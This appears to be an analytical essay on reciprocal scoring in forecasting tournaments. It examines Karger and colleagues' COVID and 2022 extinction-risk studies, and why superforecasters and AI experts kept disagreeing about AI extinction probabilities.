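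The prizes may also have discouraged forecasters from giving similar answers. Lehmann complains that many experiments of this kind pay only the top scorers, which changes the incentives the theory assumes. With more than 400 people competing for five bonuses, a forecaster who gives a central answer may have little chance of winning, so she has some reason to gamble on an unusual one. She wouldn't have that reason if the prize fell smoothly with distance from the target, as in the 2021 model.

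### Study 2: two teams predicting each other

Study 2 was closer to the procedure that Karger and colleagues recommend. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no sudden change in policy, and then estimated them again as if the government had immediately adopted one of eleven policies or one of two bundles of policies. The difference between the two estimates was the forecasters' estimate of how many lives a policy would save. The prizes rewarded estimates that were close to the other team's medians.

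The tournament lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days. After that, they could read their own team's message board and see their team's median forecast, but they had no contact with the other team.

The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021. It was lower away from the middle of the distribution, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th percentile in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence that reciprocal scoring produces stable rankings.

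It isn't clear how much of the agreement came from the payment. No other teams made the same forecasts without a prize for matching, and both teams could draw on the same epidemiological models and news stories. A little of the agreement follows from the definitions. A bundle should save at least as many lives as each policy in it, and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people should save at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than fifty. That settles seven of the 78 pairwise comparisons in advance. The 2021 correlation rests on only five policies. With so few, even a perfect match between the two rankings could not produce the p-value below 0.001 that the paper reports.

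Karger and colleagues also list as an advantage that reciprocal scoring can avoid "bimodal forecast distributions with ambiguous interpretations", meaning forecasts that form two separate clusters. This goal is understandable for an adviser who has to rank mask mandates against school closures by the end of the month. But in a tournament on AI extinction, two clusters might be the most important finding, and a method that tends to remove such clusters would hide it.

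The teams also agreed on numbers that were much too low. Their combined median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the country recorded just under 379,000. They did worse on 2021, with a median forecast of about 110,000. The median forecaster thought there was only a 5% chance that deaths that year would exceed 300,000, but by 29 September the count was already just under 317,000. The payment may not have caused these errors, because Karger and colleagues note that other projections for 2020 were similarly low. Still, anyone in August 2020 who took agreement between two independent teams of excellent forecasters as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled.

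The policy rankings are harder to check. Later research on Europe found, as the teams had predicted, that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among the single policies, and several later analyses found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be partly because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

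### What the exit survey says about shading

As mentioned earlier, seven of the 19 people who answered the survey after Study 2 said that they sometimes misreported their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The reasons they gave are more informative than the average:

| Reason for reporting something other than a true belief | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| My team's median was a good proxy for the other team's, even if inaccurate | 7 |
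| I could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| The other group might be biased in a certain direction | 4 |
| The other group might not have information that I had | 3 |

All seven appear to have moved toward their own team's median, which the tournament platform showed them. Theory predicts this shading when people have a visible number to aim at. Some of the seven also expected bias or thought they had private information, so the paper's remedies for those two problems didn't fully work, even on a topic where the forecasters had no obvious camps.

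Karger and colleagues call the 15% difference minimal, but whether it was small depends on how far the forecasters' beliefs were from their target. Suppose a forecaster believed 330,000 people would die and expected the other team's median to be 280,000. Cutting her forecast by 15% would bring it to about 280,000. If she expected a median of 230,000, the same cut would close about half the gap.

The effect on disagreement about AI extinction depends heavily on how people shade their forecasts. If they shade by a fixed 15% of their own number, someone who believes 3% reports 2.55% and someone who believes 0.38% reports 0.44%, so their reports still differ by a factor of nearly six. But if each side moves halfway from its own belief to what it expects the other side to report, only a third of the log-odds gap remains in the two-group model. The survey doesn't show which description is better,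 because respondents weren't asked how far they thought they were from the other team.

I expect the fixed-percentage version to be too optimistic, because people whose beliefs are far from the target have more to gain by moving toward it.

### Tests on rare events

None of the ten questions in Study 1 was about a rare event, and Study 2 did not cover rare events either. Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare ones. In a reply to criticism by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the superforecasting programme needed questions that resolved quickly, and they say it is unclear how much its methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

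The closest test to the extinction case is *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), by Atanasov and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock. According to Lehmann's summary, they studied how different scoring rules affect people's judgments of low-probability events. One method was proxy scoring, which applies a proper scoring rule but replaces the outcome with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their average. Under a Brier-type rule, a forecaster who expects that average to be 2% does best by reporting 2%, whatever she believes about the event. This incentive is much like that of reciprocal scoring.

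Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. This is encouraging, and a little surprising because squared-error rules penalize mistakes near zero only lightly. Perhaps people try harder when they know someone will score them.

However, compression can itself make individual forecasts more accurate. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and two forecasters believe 0.5% and 4.5%. If a matching prize leads both to move halfway to their average of 2.5%, they report 1.5% and 3.5%. Both forecasts are now more accurate and the gap between them has halved, though neither forecaster has learned anything. An experiment therefore has to measure spread separately from accuracy, but Lehmann's summary of the findings covers only accuracy.

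Court and colleagues (2018) provide older evidence from a task with larger uncertainties but no extreme probabilities. According to Lehmann, they asked people to predict the box-office revenue of films in Australia and paid them more for being close to the median answer. Participants did better than random guessing. They were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers compared their answers with actual revenue, but those questions may have been easier, and it isn't clear how well participants understood the median rule. The study had only 167 participants and no control group.

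### Lehmann's verdict on the wider evidence

Lehmann's review also covers experiments on other ways of paying people when nobody can check their answers, and some show that such payment can backfire. Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers repeatedly report a simple signal they had received, and paid them according to how their reports compared with other people's. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed wage were more truthful. Forecasters in a one-off tournament have fewer chances to learn to coordinate, and a fixed wage looks especially good when telling the truth takes no work, as here. But the workers coordinated through the game alone, and a widely published median could help forecasters coordinate too.

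Other results are more favourable. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked participants which of two boxes was the "true" one. Participants could draw marbles from the true box for more evidence if they first did tedious unpaid work. People who bet on the correct answer did the most work. Those who bet on other people's answers did less, but significantly more than those on a flat fee. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy, so this is cleaner evidence than Study 1 that peer payment itself increases effort. However, the experiment measured effort and accuracy, and the participants had no prior disagreement to hide.

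An experiment can also find no difference because participants didn't notice the incentives. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) compared ordinary prediction markets, which pay according to the outcome, with markets that pay according to their own closing price. The two were equally accurate, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that Lehmann wonders whether they understood how the markets differed.

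Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to test peer payment for long-term forecasting, but their experiment had a weakness similar to Study 1's. They matched participants with forecasts from an earlier tournament that had rewarded accuracy, so participants weren't playing against people who faced the same incentives. The participants' forecasts were also worse than random guessing.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is "sparse and weak", and he doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He mostly blames complexity, since an incentive can't work if people don't understand it. Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain than most of the alternatives, and he calls its first results very promising. He also argues that these methods should be compared with simply asking people what they think, because no one can use a Brier score where the truth is unavailable.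 By that standard, Study 1 is encouraging about accuracy on short-run questions. Finding out whether the extra effort is worth some loss of visible disagreement on AI would take a different experiment.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on this question would recruit people who already disagree about AI extinction risk and randomly assign them to different payment rules. The XPT brought together people who disagreed, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few of them changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. But we can't tell from this what the same people would have forecast under a different payment rule.

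The organiser could recruit a worried camp and a sceptical camp, tell everyone roughly what each camp thinks, and randomly assign the members of each camp to four conditions:

| Condition | What each person reports | Prize for matching the other camp |
|---|---|---|
| Own only | Own forecast | None |
| Unpaid peer | Own forecast and peer forecast | None |
| Paid peer | Own forecast and peer forecast | On the peer forecast |
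| Single number | One forecast | On that forecast |

The main outcomes are the log-odds gap between the camps' own forecasts and the spread within each camp. A smaller gap under "single number" than under "own only" would show the full effect of the 2021 design. A smaller gap under "paid peer" than under "unpaid peer" would mean that the prize affected people's own forecasts even though it did not reward those forecasts. A smaller gap under "unpaid peer" than under "own only" would mean that thinking about the other side's answer is enough on its own to reduce disagreement.

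These comparisons still wouldn't show whether people had shaded their forecasts or been persuaded. To find out, the organiser could pay out the prizes and then ask everyone again, anonymously and with no reward for matching. People had probably been shading if the gap reopened, and had probably changed their minds if it stayed closed. For questions that do resolve, Lehmann suggests offering people a fair bet on the outcome and checking whether they bet in line with their forecasts. The organiser could do this by including some AI questions that close within a few months, and could also use them to check whether accuracy and spread moved together.

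An experiment comparing two conditions would need about 400 people, 100 from each camp in each condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a prize that removes 40% of a gap the size of the XPT's. This assumes that forecasts within each camp have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. If the organiser also recorded everyone's forecast before the random assignment, and the earlier and later forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, about 145 people would be enough, which is fewer than took part in the XPT. The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses, which a pilot study could replace with estimates.

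Recruiting experts would be harder than analysing the results. There are few AI experts, many are well paid, and a $100 prize might not change what they write. The organiser should therefore randomise the size of the prize too. If the gap shrank steadily as the prize grew, the organiser could estimate r, the weight that forecasters put on matching.

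## The 2022 tournament: what was paid and how far opinions moved

The XPT lacked that experiment's comparison groups, so its results can't isolate the prize's effect. They do show how far apart two groups can remain after months of argument during which they were offered money for predicting each other's forecasts.

### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Rose Hadshar, in another post written with the institute, has the two numbers reversed. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table of AI forecasts includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

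The dropout figures agree with Williams. A reader's comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. With 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completing the tournament, those rates imply that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started. The numbers of finishers come from *Deep Analysis*, which the language model Claude wrote for The Unjournal, a group that publishes reviews of research. It compares the 2023 working paper with the 2025 journal article and is labeled as unverified, so its quotations from the two papers need some caution, though these numbers check out.

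More than 500 people expressed interest in taking part, according to the same comparison. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The resulting experts were not a random sample of people who work on these risks. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement, so recruiting differently might have changed the expert median and perhaps narrowed the gap.

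Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams. In the fourth and last stage, each mixed team could also read another mixed team's arguments. The teams wrote up the main reasons their members had given for high and low forecasts. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022.

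### Which answers earned money

For each question with a date after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, the reciprocal score depended on how well they predicted the two groups' answers, not on their own forecasts of the event.

This is the "shadowing" that Karger and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, but with two reference groups instead of one. The prize therefore gave nobody a direct reason to misstate their own forecast.

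Because there were two reference groups, forecasters also earned more if they understood how the groups disagreed. Someone who predicted 1% for both groups would have scored badly on both medians.

Forecasters had one indirect way to profit from a dishonest forecast. The medians they were predicting were calculated from their own forecasts, so a forecaster could shift her own answer to bring her group's median closer to her prediction of it. But with 88 superforecasters answering, one person could move the median by at most about one place in the ordered list of forecasts. Each of the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question had slightly more influence, but hardly enough to make this worthwhile.

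According to Hadshar's description, the reciprocal scheme did not cover forecasts for 2030 and earlier, presumably because the organisers could wait for those outcomes. Scoring against outcomes wouldn't have given people much reason to be careful about AI extinction, since the Brier score hardly distinguishes 0.02% from 0.0001%.

The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, and the institute describes bonuses for people who both argued persuasively and predicted others well. One participant also mentions money "for just keeping at it". There was no reward for changing one's own mind, so if the persuasion prizes affected the gap at all, they may have encouraged people to defend their initial positions.

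The remaining pulls toward the middle were indirect effects of predicting other people's answers. The XPT probably strengthened them, because participants could see each other's forecasts while still revising their own, and teammates might know each other's identities.

The background material may have mattered more than the prize. Its section on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One participant who gave a 22% chance of extinction suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the extreme and hadn't wanted to go above it. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps leading to disaster, with their own numbers.

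Anchoring of this kind can be very strong. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different example probabilities. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The superforecasters' final median is consistent with this, at less than a tenth of the 5% that appeared so often in the background material. The experts' median was 3%, which is close enough to 5% that anchoring is harder to dismiss.

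### The AI forecasts

Hadshar gives the median forecasts for three dates. The last three columns of the table show the distance between the groups, using the measures described in the introduction.

| Event and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.30 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 3.61 |
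| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 | 2.09 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 | 3.56 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 7 | 1.97 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 6 | 1.84 |

The two groups' forecasts are closer together in ratio and log-odds for later dates, but further apart in percentage points. The same people answered all the questions, so neither trend reflects a change of mind. The ratios fall because the groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median for 2050 is 37% of their median for 2100, while the superforecasters' is 8%. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but it suggests that the experts put about five times as much risk as the superforecasters on the second half of the century, and 37 times as much on the years before 2050.

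The log-odds gap on extinction is 5.30 for 2030, where reciprocal scoring didn't apply, and 3.61 for 2050, where it did. But the gap falls by almost as much again between 2050 and 2100, although reciprocal scoring applied to both. The date alone can evidently have a large effect, so the 2030 questions can't serve as the missing comparison without reciprocal scoring, and the drop after 2030 is no evidence that the scoring narrowed the gap.

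The group medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group and some overlap between the two. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. So at least three experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster, while half of the experts said 3% or more. The participant who said 22% was more than twice as far from those three experts, in log-odds, as the two group medians were from each other.

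The published confidence intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, not how widely individual forecasts are spread. An interval gets narrower as more people answer, and it can be narrow even if a quarter of them are convinced that the risk is enormous. One reader of the announcement noticed that, for extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only twice the lower end, which can easily be mistaken for near-agreement.

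The groups also disagreed about the risk of extinction from all causes, which experts put at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. Karger, one of the tournament's designers, remarks on how large these figures are in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

### Who left and who moved

About a third of the participants left before the end, and experts left at a much higher rate than superforecasters. The superforecasters' share of participants therefore rose from 53% at the start to 65% at the end. This shift would probably have lowered the median for all participants even if nobody had revised a forecast. Reporting a separate median for each group avoids this problem.

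They don't avoid the problem that people who leave may differ from people who stay. Hadshar compares the full groups with the participants who answered a survey after the tournament. The respondents had given lower forecasts of AI extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the median was 0.225% for respondents and 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 2% for respondents and 3% for the whole group. Answering the survey isn't the same as finishing the tournament, but this suggests that the more worried people in both groups were more likely to drop out. The gap between superforecasters and experts is similar either way, at 2.20 in log-odds for respondents and 2.09 for everyone.

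The main medians include forecasts from 88 superforecasters, but only 72 completed all four stages, so at least 16 of the 88 left early and missed some of the discussion. Including them makes the medians more representative of the people recruited, but a little worse at showing how four months of argument changed opinions.

Still, nobody who has described the tournament claims that opinions moved much. The institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. In the journal article, Karger and colleagues say that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to use team competition and money to encourage experts and superforecasters to combine their knowledge and skill into estimates both groups could accept. On AI, the two groups finished about as far apart as they started.

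### Why the groups didn't converge

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were Bayesians, meaning people who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in. Months of sharing arguments should have brought such people closer together. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited time and patience, looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and had little fear of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These people also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

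Both observations fit the explanation, but the pattern across dates would also appear without any bias. Someone who thinks AI will look fairly ordinary until it becomes capable enough to escape human control would make ordinary forecasts about the next few years and alarming ones about 2100, even if she read the evidence fairly. According to a reader who quotes the XPT report, it found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least worried participants on 45 shorter-run indicators, which this account would also predict. Measured as a ratio, the two groups' disagreement about AI extinction was largest for 2030, the nearest date.

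Even perfect Bayesians need not converge if they start from different probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new log-odds are her old log-odds plus the strength of the evidence. Suppose both groups agree that an argument doubles the odds of extinction. The experts go from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%. Both have updated correctly, but the log-odds gap is still 2.09 and the percentage-point gap has nearly doubled. The gap would close only if they disagreed about what the evidence shows and then resolved that disagreement, or if one side gave up its starting point.

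The survey after the tournament gives some idea of what those starting points were. Respondents were asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI was defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They were also asked about transformative AI, defined as AI that pushes world economic output in some year more than 15% above its previous peak. The first row of the table gives their forecasts from the tournament itself.

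| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 2.20 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 1.84 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 1.12 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 0.89 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 0.53 |

The gap for 2100 shrinks by only about a sixth when forecasters assume AGI, but by about half when they assume transformative AI. For 2200, the groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about two. A good part of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether very powerful AI will arrive and how quickly things would go wrong afterwards.

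These comparisons are rough because only about two dozen experts answered, many of the medians are round numbers, and the survey asked about "human extinction" without the tournament's detailed definition. The superforecasters' medians were 0.225% overall and 1% with AGI. A person who gave both answers could put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, and one reader found it hard to believe that anyone expected AGI to take that long. The two medians may come from different people, so they don't have to be consistent. People may also have thought harder about AGI when a question mentioned it.

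Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of his peers, gave a similar explanation. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. In his account, many superforecasters saw recent progress as more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on a mathematical theory of causation, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable.

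That story supports another explanation, that people didn't discuss AI thoroughly enough to change their minds. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread persuasion over 59 questions and asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might pass human abilities. He also thought that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

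Other participants described doing a lot of work for little exchange. One spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics. At that pace, initial forecasts on 59 questions would take almost 90 hours, before any discussion. He remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and he never got to know his team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said he couldn't recall ever changing his mind in a written comment thread and had wanted to set up calls.

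Some of the contributions were poor, according to a few people who chose to comment online. One participant, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, wrote that he wasn't really one and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. One member of that group held that human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Someone else saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Another participant said the best discussions came in the later stages, after many of the critics had presumably lost interest.

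Low engagement probably isn't the whole explanation, because the most active participants also barely changed their opinions. But activity across dozens of questions is only a rough measure of how carefully someone examined the case for AI risk, so McCluskey's complaint could still be right.

Uneven expertise could have kept each group from moving toward the other's view. An AI researcher may know much more than a superforecaster about how the systems work, but no more about wars, pathogens or how governments respond to emergencies. Several teams' arguments against extinction were about logistics, such as the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places. Each group could reasonably think the other was an authority on the less important half of the question. McCluskey didn't see much evidence that either group knew a lot about the subject that he didn't, and wondered whether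 many of the updates that did occur were "the blind leading the blind".

The format may also have made it hard to back down. The Delphi method, an older way of combining expert opinion, keeps participants anonymous and gives them controlled summaries of what others said, so they can revise their views without losing face. Forecasters in the XPT were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage and saw each other's forecasts earlier than in many Delphi exercises. In journal article passages quoted by *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues say their decision on anonymity may have been a mistake and suggest keeping judgments anonymous throughout the next tournament. One commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

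The Unjournal openly reviewed the working paper in 2024, publishing *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and a second evaluation three days later. *Deep Analysis* summarises the evaluators' concerns, which overlap with what participants said. It lists the choice of experts, the lack of training, possible anchoring on the earlier forecasts, and bias from people dropping out. It also criticises the statistics, including confidence intervals that don't properly capture uncertainty and the lack of estimates of how far forecasts depended on one another. Teammates who read the same comments don't give independent answers, so treating them as independent makes the group medians look more certain than they are.

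### What the lack of movement rules out

If the solo forecasts in the first stage were honest, the later stages can't have narrowed the gap between the groups very much. In the two-group model, forecasters who gave half their weight to matching would have erased two thirds of the log-odds gap. The actual gap did not shrink by that much. Even if it had shrunk by a tenth, that would imply a weight on matching of only about 0.05. This is fairly good evidence that people can spend months predicting each other's forecasts for money, and give their own separately, without converging on a consensus, but it isn't evidence about the single-number design of 2021.

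The assumption about the first stage could be wrong. Participants who knew they would have to predict the groups' medians might have moderated their own forecasts from the beginning, so the gap could have started too narrow and stayed that way. Very strong moderation is implausible, because a weight of 0.5 on matching would produce the published medians of 3% and 0.38% only if the experts believed about 20% and the superforecasters about 0.05%. But with a weight of 0.1, true beliefs of 3.8% and 0.30% would produce the same medians, and nobody could detect such slight moderation from the published figures.

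Forecasts within each group could also have moved closer together while the medians stayed stable. People with unusual views, such as the participant who said 22%, could have moved toward the middle of their own group without changing the gap between experts and superforecasters.

Opposing influences may also have cancelled out. Prizes for persuasion, public commitments and team loyalty gave people reasons to stick with their own views, while visible forecasts and the task of predicting the medians drew attention to what everyone else thought. The medians would have stayed the same whether these influences were all weak or strong but balanced. Distinguishing these cases would have required a second set of teams that had the same documents and discussions but were not paid to predict others' forecasts.

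## Why forecasters who predicted others well gave lower risk estimates

The prize for peer forecasts didn't bring the two groups' estimates together in 2022, but it let the organisers score how well each participant predicted other people's forecasts. Participants with high scores gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. If this skill is a sign of good judgment, the low estimates deserve extra weight, and readers can set aside many of the high ones. If the pattern comes mostly from how the score works, giving the low estimates extra weight would hide a real disagreement.

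### How large the difference was

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives the XPT's results for participants sorted into fifths by intersubjective accuracy. Superforecasters in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

The gap in risk estimates between the best and worst predictors is larger than the better-known gap between experts and superforecasters. The best and worst predictors are 2.9 apart in log-odds among superforecasters and 3.7 apart among experts. The median expert estimate of 6% and the median superforecaster estimate of 1% are only 1.8 apart.

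For AI, Hadshar compares the top fifth of predictors in each group with the whole group rather than with the bottom fifth, which makes the difference look smaller. Even so, the best-predicting superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-predicting AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

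| Event and date | Top fifth of superforecasters | Top fifth of AI experts | Log-odds gap, top fifths | Log-odds gap, full groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 1.10 | 5.30 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.08% | 3.69 | 3.61 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.24% | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.46% | 0.5% | 0.08 | 1.97 |
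| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 3% | 0.51 | 1.84 |

Among the best predictors, there is half as much disagreement about AI extinction by 2100, and almost none about AI catastrophe by 2050. On two of the six questions, though, the gap hardly changes. The top fifths contain 16 superforecasters and only five AI experts, so one unusual expert could move the experts' median a long way, and the differences between rows may not mean much. The general direction is clearer, because on every question both top fifths were closer to the typical superforecaster than to the typical AI expert.

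### What the score measured

Hadshar explains the XPT's score in words. Participants scored higher the closer their peer forecasts came to the two groups' actual forecasts. The 2021 design measured closeness by squared distance, and the choice of scale matters a lot for small probabilities.

Superforecasters were better overall than experts at predicting other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, this was entirely because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well.

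Hadshar suggests that forecasters who predicted others well may have given lower risk estimates because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Knowing each other's opinions helps them win the prize, but it has little to do with whether AI will cause human extinction.

### The case for trusting the better predictors

Clancy gives the most direct argument for taking the pattern seriously. A forecaster plausibly has to understand the other side's position to predict what it will say. If the people who understand both positions best give low estimates, that is some reason to think the low estimates are right. For example, a sceptic who knows that the typical expert estimates 3%, and can explain why, has at least considered the experts' case, while someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks most people agree with her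 may never have heard the objections.

The argument matters to Clancy because his report weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from such pandemics about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right, and intersubjective accuracy is one of his three reasons. He then multiplies the remaining 25% by two other probabilities, each 50%, and gets a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. If he had considered the two groups equally likely to be right, he would have got 12.5%.

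Another of Clancy's reasons is that people who are pessimistic about one risk tend to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy infers that one side has a general bias, and he suspects it is the pessimists. He argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes might well choose to study them, whereas feedback from short-run tournaments would correct superforecasters who were too optimistic about everything.

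Clancy may be right about that, but his two reasons overlap. People who give high numbers on every question will probably also expect high numbers from everyone else, which would lower their scores on many questions. In that case, the low scores and the general pessimism have the same cause, and Clancy shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

Forecasters can also predict a median without understanding anyone's argument. XPT participants could see their teammates' forecasts, and someone who copied the typical number would have done well. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Peter McCluskey couldn't get some sceptics to look closely at AI, but they may still have known very well what other superforecasters would say.

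Understanding the other side doesn't necessarily lower a worried person's estimate either. Karger told 80,000 Hours that in a later project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end but still barely converged.

### Projection and the floor at zero

Karger and colleagues report in their journal article that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. One explanation is projection, or using one's own opinion as a starting point for guessing what others think. Sceptics may do this too, but it would make their guesses much less inaccurate, because a probability can't fall below zero.

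Suppose the group's median forecast is 1%. One forecaster believes the risk is 0.1% and another believes it is 20%, and each predicts a median halfway between their own belief and the actual median. They are equally prone to projection and know equally little about the group. The table shows how they would score on different scales.

| How they predict and how the organiser scores them | Believes 0.1% | Believes 20% | Ratio of squared errors |
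|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway in percentage points, scored in percentage points | Predicts 0.55%, off by 0.45 | Predicts 10.5%, off by 9.5 | 446 |
| Halfway in percentage points, scored in log-odds | Predicts 0.55%, off by 0.60 | Predicts 10.5%, off by 2.45 | 17 |
| Halfway in log-odds, scored in log-odds | Predicts 0.32%, off by 1.16 | Predicts 4.8%, off by 1.60 | 1.9 |

With squared distance in percentage points, the worried person's error is about 450 times the sceptic's. Even someone who thought extinction was impossible would be off by only half a percentage point, while someone who was sure of it would be off by 49.5. If people think in log-odds and the organiser scores them that way, the ratio falls to about two. The remaining difference arises because 20% is still further from 1% than 0.1% is on that scale. A person who believed 9% would do about as well as the sceptic.

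It can be rational for forecasters to project their own views onto others. In the shared-prior model discussed earlier, a forecaster who has seen alarming evidence should expect others to have seen some of it too, so she will tend to predict a median that is too high. Months of reading other people's forecasts should have corrected an honest mistake about what those people believed. This favours the explanation that Karger and colleagues prefer, which is that forecasters searched for evidence in a biased way. But McCluskey says he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Someone whose teammates were unusually worried would have had a decent reason both to raise her own forecast and to expect high forecasts from everyone else.

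### How much of the pattern projection explains

A rough calculation shows what the XPT would have found if projection were the only factor. It assumes a group whose beliefs about extinction have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the same guess as in the proposed experiment. Everyone predicts a number halfway, in percentage points, between their own belief and the group's median, and nobody understands the debate better than anyone else. The table compares the median beliefs of the best and worst predictors in this imaginary group with the XPT's figures for extinction from all causes.

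| Group | Worst fifth, calculated | Worst fifth, XPT | Best fifth, calculated | Best fifth, XPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median 1%) | 6.5% | 7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Experts (median 6%) | 30% | 32% | 5.7% | 1.1% |

Projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's views, is enough to produce high estimates among the worst predictors, and they come out about as high as those observed. The match is partly luck, since a different assumption about the spread of estimates would have given different numbers. The figures of 7% and 32% are therefore weak evidence that worried people misunderstand the debate.

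Projection has a harder time explaining the best predictors. It implies that their own beliefs should be close to the median, but in the XPT they were well below it, especially among the experts. The calculation also favors projection because it has each person predict only one median, while participants had to predict both groups. If both predictions counted equally, projection would imply that the best-scoring superforecasters were those who put the risk at about 3.5%, halfway between the two medians, and that some of those with the lowest beliefs were among the worst.

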